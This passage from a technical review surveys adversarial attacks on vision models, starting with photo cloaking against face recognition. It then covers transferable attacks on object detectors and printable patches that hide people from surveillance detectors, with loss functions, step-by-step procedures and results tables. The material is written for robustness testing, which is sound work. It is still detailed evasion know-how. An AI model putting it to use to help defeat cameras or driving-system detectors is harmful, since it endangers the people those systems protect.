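These tools protect only against recognition by software, since friends should still recognise the person in the photograph. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which neither a recogniser nor a human observer can identify the person. It considers digital methods the most flexible kind of protection but also the most vulnerable to re-identification, partly because an identifiable original exists before the software alters it.

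### Does the protection last?

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that altered photographs cannot protect anyone for long in the second situation. Once a company has copied a photograph, the perturbation in that copy is fixed. The company can keep the file and try every new recogniser on it for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, which may be decades. The protection fails if any one of those recognisers works.

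The tests used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person altered all of their own photographs in the gallery, and the recogniser was then given unaltered photographs of that person to identify. With a standard recogniser, the error rate was 8% for unprotected people and 55% to 77% for those using Fawkes or LowKey.

A company can defeat this protection without waiting, because the tools are public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on photographs of half the people in the collection and fine-tuned the recogniser to treat altered and unaltered versions alike. The error rate for protected people then fell to that of the average user. A separate detector identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, which would let a company discard them or single out the people who use such tools.

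The team also tested recognisers that had not been trained against the tools. The first version of Fawkes, which had been downloaded 500,000 times, worked only on the recogniser it had used as its surrogate. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, transferred to several older recognisers but failed on MagFace and on a recogniser the team had built by fine-tuning CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the CLIP-based recogniser.

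The team presents these failures as evidence that protection fades with time, but the dates don't quite support this. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The failures are ordinary poor transfer to designs the tools had not used as surrogates. They still matter, because future recognisers will also have designs that today's tools haven't used.

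A test on ImageNet classifiers shows more directly how transfer changes over time. Adversarial examples made on an ensemble of four networks available in 2015 fooled other models of that period but hardly affected later ones. That test used PGD, a fairly basic attack. The strongest attack in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark transferred well from ResNet-50, one of those four networks, to a vision transformer. So using an old surrogate doesn't rule out transfer to newer designs, but people posting photographs in 2015 couldn't have used this attack, which was invented years later.

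The Face-Off retest is evidence to the contrary, since its files still worked after two years. But it covered only one pair of faces over a short period, and it tested the first situation, in which the person submits an altered photograph to an existing service.

Supporters of photo protection have a few possible replies:

- **Update the tool.** Fawkes 1.0 did improve on its predecessor, but an update can't reach photographs that a company has already copied. When half of a person's photographs carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the recogniser that version 1.0 targets.
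- **Cooperate with other users.** Even one unaltered photograph in the gallery greatly weakens the protection, and earlier researchers proposed collaborative schemes to deal with this. Radiya-Dixit's team answers that a company can simply use photographs from before such tools existed, and many people have some online.
- **Vary the perturbation secretly for each user.** This might stop a company from training against the tool, though the team calls the design of such an attack an open problem. It would not help against a better recogniser.

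The experiments used curated photographs and protected only one person at a time, which favoured the company. Other conditions favoured the user. For example, all the photographs were already aligned, so the experiments did not test whether the perturbation still works after an unfamiliar face detector has processed the photograph. Croft's results suggest that this step could make it much less effective.

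I find the objection convincing for anyone who needs lasting anonymity, mainly because the fine-tuning result doesn't depend on predictions about future recognisers. It is weaker for someone who only wants to make a search harder today on a service whose operator hasn't trained against the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also accept that the advantage shifts to the user in the first situation, because the operator must commit to a defence before the user chooses how to alter the photograph. For lasting privacy, they recommend laws that restrict face recognition.

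## Object detection: perturbing the whole image

An attack on a face recogniser tries to change one number, the similarity score. An attack on a detector can target each box's class score, objectness, position or size, or, in a two-stage detector, the list of candidate regions. The attacks below all spread a faint change over the image. They differ mainly in which of the surrogate's outputs they attack, though some instead attack something that most detectors share.

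### Which output to attack

An attack on candidate regions or objectness scores is a good test only when the surrogate and victim both compute them. Every detector outputs class scores and box positions, so these are the natural targets when the victim is unknown, but published comparisons give conflicting results on which of the two attacks transfers better.

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, used YOLOv3 as the surrogate with a budget of 16 and found that class scores were the best target. The average mAP of eight other detectors fell from 42.4 to 25.0 after an attack on class scores, but only to 36.0 after one on box sizes. The researchers suggest that this is because most detectors contain a pre-trained classifier. But the attack on box sizes was also much weaker on YOLOv3 itself, where it left an mAP of 14.7, compared with 1.2 for the attack on class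 scores, so part of the gap is not due to transfer.

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Four unseen detectors averaged 37.5 mAP after PGD on class scores and 31.3 after PGD on box positions. But they averaged only 20.7 after DAG, an older attack that also works on class scores. How an attack uses the class scores seems to matter more than whether it targets scores or positions.

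### DAG and LGP

DAG, as described earlier, pushes every candidate box that contains an object towards a random wrong label. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the raw score of class $c$ for box $i$, $y_i$ the correct label and $y'_i$ the wrong one. At each step, DAG lowers

$$L(x^{adv}) = \sum_{i \in B_t} \big[z_{i,y_i}(x^{adv}) - z_{i,y'_i}(x^{adv})\big]$$

where $B_t$ contains only the boxes that still have the correct label at step $t$. Boxes that the attack has already fooled drop out of the sum, so the gradient concentrates on the ones that remain. The attack stops when none are left or it runs out of steps. Because it covers many near-duplicate boxes, it has a better chance of also spoiling the slightly different boxes that another detector produces.

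LGP, the attack that Li and colleagues introduced, uses fewer boxes but attacks more of their properties:

1. On the clean image, assign ten candidate boxes to each object, five with the greatest overlap and five with the highest scores.
2. At each step, find the detector's current boxes that best match these, since the boxes move as the image changes.
3. Push the matched boxes towards the "background" class, away from the object and towards a wrong size (a tenth of the width and height on COCO).
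4. Concentrate the change on objects that the detector still finds.

LGP penalizes visible change in its loss and has no fixed budget, so Li and colleagues matched the attacks by image quality, at a PSNR of about 40 dB. The table gives mAP for attacks made on Faster R-CNN. ATSS, FCOS and GFL are one-stage detectors, and DetectoRS is two-stage.

| Attack | DetectoRS | ATSS | GFL | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
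| None | 61.0 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| PGD on class scores | 44.4 | 29.5 | 43.7 | 32.2 |
| PGD on box positions | 41.7 | 17.8 | 43.1 | 22.6 |
| TOG | 41.4 | 20.0 | 42.7 | 27.5 |
| DAG | 27.6 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 10.6 |
| LGP | 30.5 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 10.9 |
| LGP on three backbones | 17.5 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 8.8 |

LGP's extra losses help on the surrogate. With the class loss alone, LGP cut Faster R-CNN's mAP (at an overlap of 0.5) from 51.0 to 10.2. Adding the size loss brought that to 4.4, and adding the position loss brought it to 2.4. But LGP transfers no better than DAG, which is six years older. Li and colleagues attribute this to DAG's looser goal, which any wrong label satisfies, whereas LGP is designed to make objects vanish.

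The attack in the last row combines perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 backbones. All four victims have a ResNet-101 or ResNeXt-101 backbone, so one of the three perturbations always comes from a model with the victim's backbone. Combining three perturbations may also change the image more than using one.

### Do two-stage surrogates transfer better?

Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples made on two-stage detectors transfer better because those detectors produce better candidate boxes. They tested one detector from each family on COCO and three others on DOTA, a set of aerial photographs. The table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5, with white-box results in brackets.

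| Images | Surrogate | Two-stage victim | One-stage victim | Transformer victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | None | 51.0 | 51.8 | 60.7 |
| COCO | Two-stage (Faster R-CNN) | (1.5) | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| COCO | One-stage (TOOD) | 17.8 | (5.9) | 24.1 |
| DOTA | None | 83.3 | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| DOTA | Two-stage (Oriented R-CNN) | (4.0) | 24.7 | 32.3 |
| DOTA | One-stage (S²A-Net) | 38.7 | (5.2) | 37.0 |
| DOTA | Transformer (AO2-DETR) | 51.5 | 49.5 | (8.5) |

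(The table omits the transformer surrogate on COCO, Deformable DETR, because its published scores appear to be in the wrong order.)

The fairest comparison uses the transformer column, because neither surrogate resembles that victim. There, the two-stage surrogate did 4.7 points better on the aerial photographs but slightly worse on COCO. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there was only one detector per family and no fixed budget.

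The evidence against transformer surrogates is stronger. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, found that examples transferred well among four versions of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN. They measure this with a transfer rate, the AP that the victim loses divided by the AP that the surrogate loses:

$$TR = \frac{AP^{\,victim}_{clean} - AP^{\,victim}_{adv}}{AP^{\,surrogate}_{clean} - AP^{\,surrogate}_{adv}}$$

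For the aerial results, this rate is 66% from the two-stage detector to the transformer, but only 42% in the other direction. A tester who attacks a transformer and finds that a convolutional victim survives has therefore learned little. The rate can also be misleading, because it can be very high for an attack that barely hurts its own surrogate.

### Backbones and dispersion reduction

All six detectors in that table have ResNet-50 backbones, which may explain much of the transfer between them. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li et al., 2022) surveyed more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% use ResNet or a close derivative. In its tests, perturbations from ResNet-based detectors worked on most other detectors. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports that attacks transfer between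 ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 versions, and from object detection to segmentation, which outlines objects pixel by pixel.

Chen and colleagues' segmentation results suggest that the backbone matters more for transfer than the number of stages. They attacked three surrogates and tested the examples on Cascade Mask R-CNN, a two-stage model with a ResNeXt backbone. Its segmentation mAP fell from 39.4 to 11.1 with the two-stage surrogate Mask R-CNN and to 11.9 with RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-101 backbone. With YOLOv3, also one-stage but with a Darknet backbone, it fell only to 18.6.

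A shared backbone does not guarantee transfer. Chow's team found that TOG hardly transferred between Faster R-CNN and SSD300, although both used a VGG16 backbone. Perhaps the two copies of VGG16 had diverged more during training than today's ResNets do.

If backbones are what detectors have in common, it makes sense to attack them directly. Dispersion reduction does this by flattening a feature map. The attacker picks a middle layer of the backbone and lowers the standard deviation of its outputs:

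$$\min_{x^{adv}}\; \mathrm{std}\big(F_l(x^{adv})\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $F_l$ gives the outputs of layer $l$. A feature map normally has high values where the layer finds something and low values elsewhere. As the values become more alike, the rest of the detector has less to distinguish an object from its surroundings. The loss needs no labels or boxes, so the attack can run on a backbone without a detection head.

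In practice, dispersion reduction transferred badly in the one comparison available here. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that flattening features in a ResNet-50 backbone cut the mAP of the Faster R-CNN built on it from 51 to 5, but lowered the mAP of FCOS, which also had a ResNet-50 backbone, by only three points. Poor tuning may explain some of the failure, since dispersion reduction was a baseline in that paper, which doesn't state the layer or number of steps.

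### The Relevance Attack

Chen and colleagues base their attack on relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a detector's output. When different detectors recognise a stop sign, their maps highlight much the same parts of the image. The Relevance Attack on Detectors (RAD) perturbs the image to destroy the surrogate's map, and the researchers expect this to damage the victim's map too.

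An interpreter computes the map by passing relevance backwards from the class scores to the pixels. In the simplest case, unit $n$ of layer $l$ receives

$$R_n^{(l)} = \sum_m \frac{a_n^{(l)} w_{nm}^{+}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'}^{(l)} w_{n'm}^{+}}\, R_m^{(l+1)}$$

Here $a_n^{(l)}$ is the unit's activation, and $w_{nm}^{+}$ is its weight to unit $m$ of the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

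RAD computes a joint map from the class scores of 20 confident boxes, then changes the image to lower the map's values. It takes ten steps, averaging the gradient over copies of the image at reduced brightness. The table gives mAP on COCO with YOLOv3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16. The noise column is a control that uses random noise.

| Victim | Clean | Noise | DAG | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
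| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 19.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 22.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 |
| Average | 42.4 | 35.2 | 27.5 | 21.1 |

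In the table, RAD more than halves the mAP of six of the eight unseen detectors, although the abstract claims this for all eight. Hybrid Task Cascade loses 49%, just under half, but EfficientDet loses only 35%. Five of the eight are two-stage detectors related to Faster R-CNN, so the eight results are not independent.

The noise control changed the image more than RAD did, with a root-mean-square change of 9 against about 6.5. RAD still did three times as much damage, so the pattern of the change clearly matters. It is less clear that relevance maps explain the damage. Without the brightness copies, RAD's average rises from 21.1 to 25.0, so 3.9 points of its 6.4-point advantage over DAG come from a technique that other attacks could also use. A fair test would give DAG the same copies.

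Chen and colleagues also tried perturbations made to fool image classifiers, and the results suggest that attackers may not need a detector as a surrogate. Ordinary PGD on a classifier harmed the detectors less than random noise did. But a generator trained on paintings to fool a classifier lowered the detectors' average mAP to 26.5, which made it slightly more effective than DAG with a detector as its surrogate.

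### Changing the context

The attacks described so far succeed if the detector makes any mistake. Making it report a particular wrong object is harder, partly because detectors also respond to an object's surroundings. For example, a detector is less likely to report a table if the objects around it are birds. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, deal with this by also changing the labels the detector gives to other objects in the scene, so that they fit the false one.

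Their method first counts how often each pair of classes appears together in a large set of photographs. It also records the typical distance between the two objects and their typical sizes. Suppose a photograph shows two birds, one above the other, and the attacker wants the detector to label the lower one as a table. The counts show that chairs are the likeliest companions of tables, with a probability of 0.46. The attack then works through a series of plans:

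1. Relabel the lower bird as a table and leave the upper one alone, so the desired output is "table, bird".
2. If that fails, also relabel the upper bird as a chair, which gives "table, chair".
3. If that fails too, add a box for a second chair that isn't there, at the average distance from a table and of average size. The desired output is now "table, chair, chair".

For each plan, the attacker treats the desired output as the correct answer and runs I-FGSM to lower the surrogate's training loss. Cai and colleagues call the extra objects helpers and allow up to five.

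The test used 500 photographs each from PASCAL VOC and COCO, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together as surrogates. An attack succeeded if the detector output the chosen label in a box that overlapped the object by more than 0.3, even if the original label remained. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six unseen detectors.

| Images | Budget | No helpers | Random helpers | Fitting helpers |
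|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 10 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | 30 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| COCO | 10 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| COCO | 20 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| COCO | 30 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 34.9 |

The largest gain on a single detector was about 21 percentage points, on Deformable DETR. The average gain was 12.8 points, but helpers with random labels and positions alone gave 9.0, so context added 3.8.

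One likely reason random helpers work so well is that they give the attacker extra attempts. After each plan, the attacker tries the image on the victim and stops if it works, which takes two to six queries. An attack without helpers has only one plan to try. If six independent attempts each had a 20% chance, at least one would succeed 74% of the time. Real attempts on the same picture are far from independent, so the true effect is much smaller, but it favours both kinds of helper over none.

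These queries also mean the method isn't a pure transfer attack. A tester can make it one by using a spare detector to choose the number of helpers, then submitting a single image to the victim.

### Balancing several detectors

Cai and colleagues combine their two surrogates in a weighted loss:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_1 + \alpha_2 L_2, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

Classifiers usually share one kind of loss, so a plain average of their losses works reasonably well. Detectors sum different kinds of error over different numbers of boxes, so their losses can differ greatly in size. If one loss is 8 and the other 2, equal weights give contributions of 4 and 1, and the attack can improve the average while barely affecting the second model. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 make both contributions 1.6. Equal losses don't ensure equal gradients, so the finished image is still worth testing on every surrogate.

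Another way to use two surrogates is to attack them in turn, starting the second attack from the result of the first. When Li and colleagues did this with Faster R-CNN and TOOD, the mAP of Deformable DETR fell to 8.9, compared with 25.8 using Faster R-CNN alone and 24.1 using TOOD alone. Adding Deformable DETR to Faster R-CNN lowered TOOD's mAP only from 13.7 to 12.9, which fits the other evidence that transformers make poor surrogates for convolutional victims. The combined attacks may have changed the image more than the single ones, since nothing capped the total change.

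### Augmentation that follows the objects

AugTrans, from Pandey, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AugTrans*, uses a single surrogate and varies the image instead. Ordinary input transformations ignore what the picture contains. AugTrans adapts them to the objects by sometimes rotating the image around the centre of an object and by enlarging it according to the size of the objects. The scale factor, before a small random distortion, is

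$$s = 1 + r\rho$$

where $r$ is the average height of the three largest boxes as a share of the image height, and ρ is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. (The width has its own factor.) If those boxes fill half the height, the image grows by 10% to 25%. If they fill a tenth, it grows by only 2% to 5%. Pandey and colleagues argue that this keeps the altered scenes realistic, so that the perturbation can't exploit odd distortions. The attack also adds noise, averages the gradient over ten altered copies and takes 160 steps.

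With a perturbation budget of 5 and a Faster R-CNN surrogate with a ResNet-50 backbone, AugTrans reduced AP on COCO as follows. The clean score for DINO, a successor to DETR, is approximate and based on published models of this size.

| Victim | Family | Clean AP | After AugTrans | With predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | One-stage | 32.6 | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| DETR | Transformer | 42.5 | 2.8 | 2.42 |
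| DINO | Transformer | about 50 | 5.4 | 6.26 |

A real attacker would have no hand-drawn labels, but taking the boxes from the surrogate's own predictions instead changes the results very little (last column).

These results seem to contradict *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which argues that attacks designed for convolutional detectors are much less effective against transformers, because transformers have no region proposals or non-maximum suppression to disrupt. But the DETR and DINO models here still have a convolutional ResNet-50 backbone, like the surrogate, and an attack that damages the backbone's features doesn't depend on the detector having a proposal stage. The results therefore don't show how AugTrans would do against a detector whose backbone is also a transformer.

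A shared backbone can't explain the result on YOLOv5s, which has a different one. Among attacks in this section, no other came close to removing 94% of AP across unrelated backbones at such a small budget, though AugTrans uses 1,600 gradients per image and many older attacks use ten. The AugTrans paper reports a single run, and it attributes its main rival's score of 8.6 on YOLOv5s to two different methods, one of them the patch attack T-SEA. Someone else should reproduce the result before testers treat it as the standard to beat.

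In a separate comparison, AugTrans left YOLOX, a later one-stage detector, with an AP of 21.4, so success on one YOLO model doesn't imply success on the next. In the same comparison, BFDA, an attack designed for transformers, reduced DETR's AP to 1.2 and DINO's to 1.8, compared with 5.8 and 6.8 for AugTrans. BFDA was slightly less effective than AugTrans on YOLOX and clearly less effective on Mask R-CNN.

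### Transfer against queries

An attacker who can query the victim doesn't have to rely on a surrogate. PRFA, the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack, needs only the boxes and top scores that a detector returns. It places blocks of noise near the objects, reverses the sign of half of each block and keeps the change if the detector does worse. It makes up to 4,000 queries per image and has a perturbation budget of about 13.

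Liang, Wu and colleagues compared PRFA with three transfer attacks made on Faster R-CNN: dispersion reduction, random resizing and shifting. The table gives mAP on 100 COCO images and has two columns for PRFA. One, which the paper compares with the transfer attacks, is for images that PRFA made by querying Faster R-CNN and that were then tried on the other detectors. The other, in the last column, is for images made by querying each victim directly.

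| Victim | Clean | Dispersion reduction | Random resizing | Shifting | PRFA, transferred | PRFA, direct queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 21 |
| ATSS | 54 | 51 | 48 | 39 | 30 | 20 |
| YOLOv3 | 45 | 43 | 43 | 40 | 22 | 24 |
| FCOS | 54 | 51 | 48 | 42 | 27 | 23 |

On Faster R-CNN, the three gradient attacks had white-box access and easily beat PRFA. On the other detectors, the transferred PRFA images did much better than the gradient attacks, and on YOLOv3 they did slightly better than querying YOLOv3 directly. This is odd if querying works by finding one model's weaknesses. Perhaps coarse blocks of noise at the full budget disturb any detector. A control with random blocks would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

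The table also understates how well transfer attacks work. Li and colleagues later tested DAG on the same images and victim models, and it reduced ATSS to 11.8 and FCOS to 10.6. Both scores are lower than PRFA achieved with around 3,400 queries per image, even though DAG's budget was only 8. The two attacks were about equal on GFL, and DAG did much better on DetectoRS (27.6 against 41 for PRFA). A good transfer attack can therefore beat a query attack, at least on these 100 images.

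The two approaches can also be combined. GARSDC, by Liang, Li and colleagues, starts from perturbations made on Faster R-CNN and SSD, then improves them with queries. It repeatedly copies parts of the better perturbation into the worse one, makes random changes and keeps those that strengthen the attack. Averaged over six detectors, it lowered mAP by 12 points more than PRFA and used about 1,000 fewer queries per image.

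Much of the benefit depends on how well the starting perturbation transfers. When Liang, Li and colleagues started PRFA from a perturbation generated on a ResNet-based surrogate, its result on GFL, which has a modified ResNet backbone, improved from 31 to 21. On YOLOX, which has a different backbone, the result stayed at 31. Adding a second starting perturbation from SSD, which has a VGG16 backbone, helped make GARSDC more effective on both detectors.

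### Matching the attack to the test

For a quick first check without a surrogate or attack code, a tester can use AOCO, a public collection that includes 5,000 COCO photographs altered with RAD. But those photographs were all made using YOLOv3 as the surrogate, which was the weakest of the three surrogates in the segmentation tests, so a good score on them is only weak evidence of robustness.

For a fuller test of an unknown detector, DAG on a ResNet-based surrogate is a strong and simple baseline. Adding a second surrogate with a different backbone will probably help more than refining the loss. If the operator's detector uses a public backbone, one run should include a surrogate with the same backbone, because an attacker could easily guess it. If the detector is transformer-based, the test should also include an attack like BFDA, because a convolutional surrogate may understate the danger.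 RAD and AugTrans are worth the extra effort when DAG fails and the operator wants to know whether the detector is robust or the attack was too weak.

The context-aware attack suits systems where a specific wrong label causes harm, such as a driver-assistance system that might mistake one road sign for another. It is unnecessary if the main concern is missed objects. Dispersion reduction is mostly useful when the tester has a backbone but no detector.

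GARSDC, which adds queries, is the more realistic test if the deployed system returns boxes and scores to anyone who asks. If the system returns neither, as with a camera that only triggers an alarm, a pure transfer test is closer to the real threat. The transfer test is most important for operators who rely on query limits as a defence.

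## Object detection: patches across detector families

Whole-image attacks compute a new perturbation for every photograph. Someone hiding from a camera can't do that, because the pattern they carry stays the same while the scene changes. An adversarial patch therefore has to work in images its maker has never seen and on detectors the maker has never tested.

### Training one patch on many images

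Most patch attacks on person detectors follow the procedure that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé introduced in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). They wanted to hide people from YOLOv2 behind a printed square about 40 cm wide. The detector's weights stay fixed, and only the patch's pixels change:

1. Run the surrogate on a collection of photographs to find the people.
2. Paste the current patch onto each person at a fixed position within the box, after randomly changing its angle, size, brightness and contrast and adding noise.
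3. Run the surrogate on the patched photographs and compute the loss.
4. Work backwards to get a gradient for the patch, update it, and repeat with the next photographs.

Because the surrogate finds the people itself, the attacker needs no labelled data and could even use footage of the place they want to enter. The loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{obj} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(p) + \lambda_2 \sum_{k}\min_{c\in C}\,\lvert p_k-c\rvert$$

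$L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image, so lowering it makes the detector miss people. The second term is the total variation of the patch $p$, which is low for smooth patterns. It squares each pixel's differences from the next pixel down and the next one across, adds the two squares, takes the square root, and sums the results over all pixels. The third term measures how far each pixel $p_k$ is from the nearest colour in $C$, the set of printable colours. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the last two terms.

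With a patch of random noise, YOLOv2 still detected 87.1% of the people it had detected before. A patch trained to lower the objectness score reduced this to 26.5%. Training to lower the class score left 77.6%, and training to lower the product of the two scores left 39.3%. Thys and colleagues noticed that attacks on the class score tend to make the detector assign a person to another class. One of their patches resembled a teddy bear, which is less useful against a detector that has no teddy bear class. They also reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and suggested training on several detectors at once.

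### T-SEA: varying one surrogate

*T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a single surrogate detector and varies the rest of the training setup. It starts from a standard bound in learning theory. If the attacker trains the patch on $N$ combinations of image and detector, the average loss on new combinations should exceed the training loss by at most about $\sqrt{\log c / N}$, where $c$ measures how many different patterns the patch could form. The attacker can therefore tighten the bound by raising $N$ or lowering $c$. The bound assumes that the training combinations are independent samples of those the patch will later be used on. Altered copies of one detector don't meet that assumption, so the bound motivates the method but doesn't guarantee transfer.

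T-SEA changes three things during training:

- **The inputs.** It slightly crops, resizes, rotates and recolours the photographs, within limits that keep them natural.
- **The patch.** With a probability of 0.9, it covers a random square of the patch with grey before pasting it. The square's sides are 0.4 times the patch's, so the attack can't depend on one small area.
- **The layers.** It randomly rescales the output of the surrogate's residual blocks, a technique called ShakeDrop.

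A residual block normally adds the output of its layers, $F(z)$, to its input $z$. ShakeDrop replaces this with

$$z' = z + (\beta + \alpha - \alpha\beta)\,F(z)$$

where β is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is a random number between 0 and 2. If β is 1, the block works as usual. If β is 0, its layers count for anywhere between nothing and double. This is close in spirit to DFANet, which drops random activations in a face recogniser. ShakeDrop doesn't apply directly to transformers, but the other two changes do.

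The tests used INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs with 614 images for training and 288 for testing. The score is mAP, with the detector's own output on unpatched images as the ground truth, so the clean score is 100 by definition. In the table, "unseen" means the average over the seven detectors not used as the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Method of Thys and colleagues, unseen | T-SEA, unseen | T-SEA, surrogate |
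|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.5 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 5.8 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.8 | 47.9 | 0.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.2 | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.9 | 42.4 | 4.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.3 | 19.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.8 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| SSD | 51.6 | 19.3 | 5.1 |

T-SEA transferred better from every surrogate, by 21 points on average. A plain grey patch left the seven detectors other than YOLOv2 at about 75, so covering part of the person explains little of the drop to 9.2 under T-SEA. The surrogate matters as much as the method, though, since the older method with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate beat T-SEA with YOLOv3 or either of the tiny networks.

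Much of the gain also comes from better-tuned training, which is simpler than varying the surrogate. Huang, Chen and colleagues first improved the older method by lowering the learning rate more gradually and training with a smaller patch. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, these two adjustments alone cut the unseen score from 36.5 to 16.6, nearly three-quarters of the total improvement. The three variations then cut it to 9.2.

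The paper's ablation uses YOLOv5, where the score on unseen detectors fell from 48.3 to 42.4 with varied inputs alone, 39.4 with ShakeDrop alone, 32.5 with the covered square alone and 19.6 with all three. The paper labels the ablation's starting point as the improved version, but both of the starting point's scores exactly match the older method's in the main results. One of the two labels is probably wrong. If the ablation's label is wrong, some of these gains may also come from the tuning.

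### Several surrogates and how to weight them

Training on several detectors is the obvious alternative, but combining their losses is difficult. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, tried five fixed weightings of YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone. One run failed to converge, and the other four produced patches that overfitted, with patterns resembling those made on one detector or the other. Their remedy is to let the weights change during training:

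$$\min_{p}\,\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i(p) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Big\lVert w-\frac{1}{K}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on detector $i$, $K$ is the number of detectors, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The inner step moves weight towards the detectors that the patch fools least, and γ controls how far the weights can differ from equal weights. The resulting patch lowered AP from 87.0 to 45.1 on YOLOv3 and from 91.0 to 47.1 on Faster R-CNN.

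The patch worked on both surrogates but did not transfer well. A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which was outside the ensemble, had an AP of 73.5 with the patch and 83.4 with random noise. A patch trained on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 lowered the AP slightly more, to 72.0, even though neither is a two-stage detector.

AdvAD, an attack aimed at driving systems, adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. To stop detectors with large losses from dominating, they reduce each detector's weight after every step in proportion to the gradient of the total loss with respect to that weight. For a weighted sum, this gradient is the detector's own loss, so the weight falls the most for the detector that is hardest to fool.

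SSD is the only detector in the main tests that AdvAD did not train on. On COCO, AdvAD lowered SSD's mAP to 32.1, compared with 37.5 for the method of Thys and colleagues, 40.1 for T-SEA and 52.1 for a plain white patch. On PASCAL VOC, the figures were 26.3, 28.8, 32.8 and 43.8. AdvAD trained on Faster R-CNN, while the other two attacks used only YOLOv5 as a surrogate, so AdvAD's advantage on Faster R-CNN comes partly from white-box access. Oddly, T-SEA did worse than the method it improves on, even on its own surrogate, so these may not be its best results.

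The ablation gives little support to AdvAD's dynamic weights, since removing them raised mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Removing the classification term from the loss made the attack stronger on SSD, where mAP fell from 32.1 to 30.3, but weaker on Faster R-CNN. Zhu and colleagues also held out each detector in turn. When they trained on an ensemble of YOLOv5 and SSD, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 33.9, about the same as the 33.6 that the older method achieved with YOLOv5 alone.

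Weighting made a far greater difference in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection* by Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026). They correct each detector's loss with a global factor, which compares overall progress across the detectors, and a local factor, which tracks how that detector's own loss is converging. The table gives AP on INRIA. DETR was apparently the only detector outside the six-detector ensemble.

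| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 72.7 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 52.9 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 2.7 | 22.5 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN | 7.6 | 7.1 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| Six detectors, losses added | 12.3 | 15.0 | 43.7 | 16.5 | 27.1 | 41.4 | 38.9 |
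| Six detectors, reweighted | 5.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 15.4 | 8.9 |

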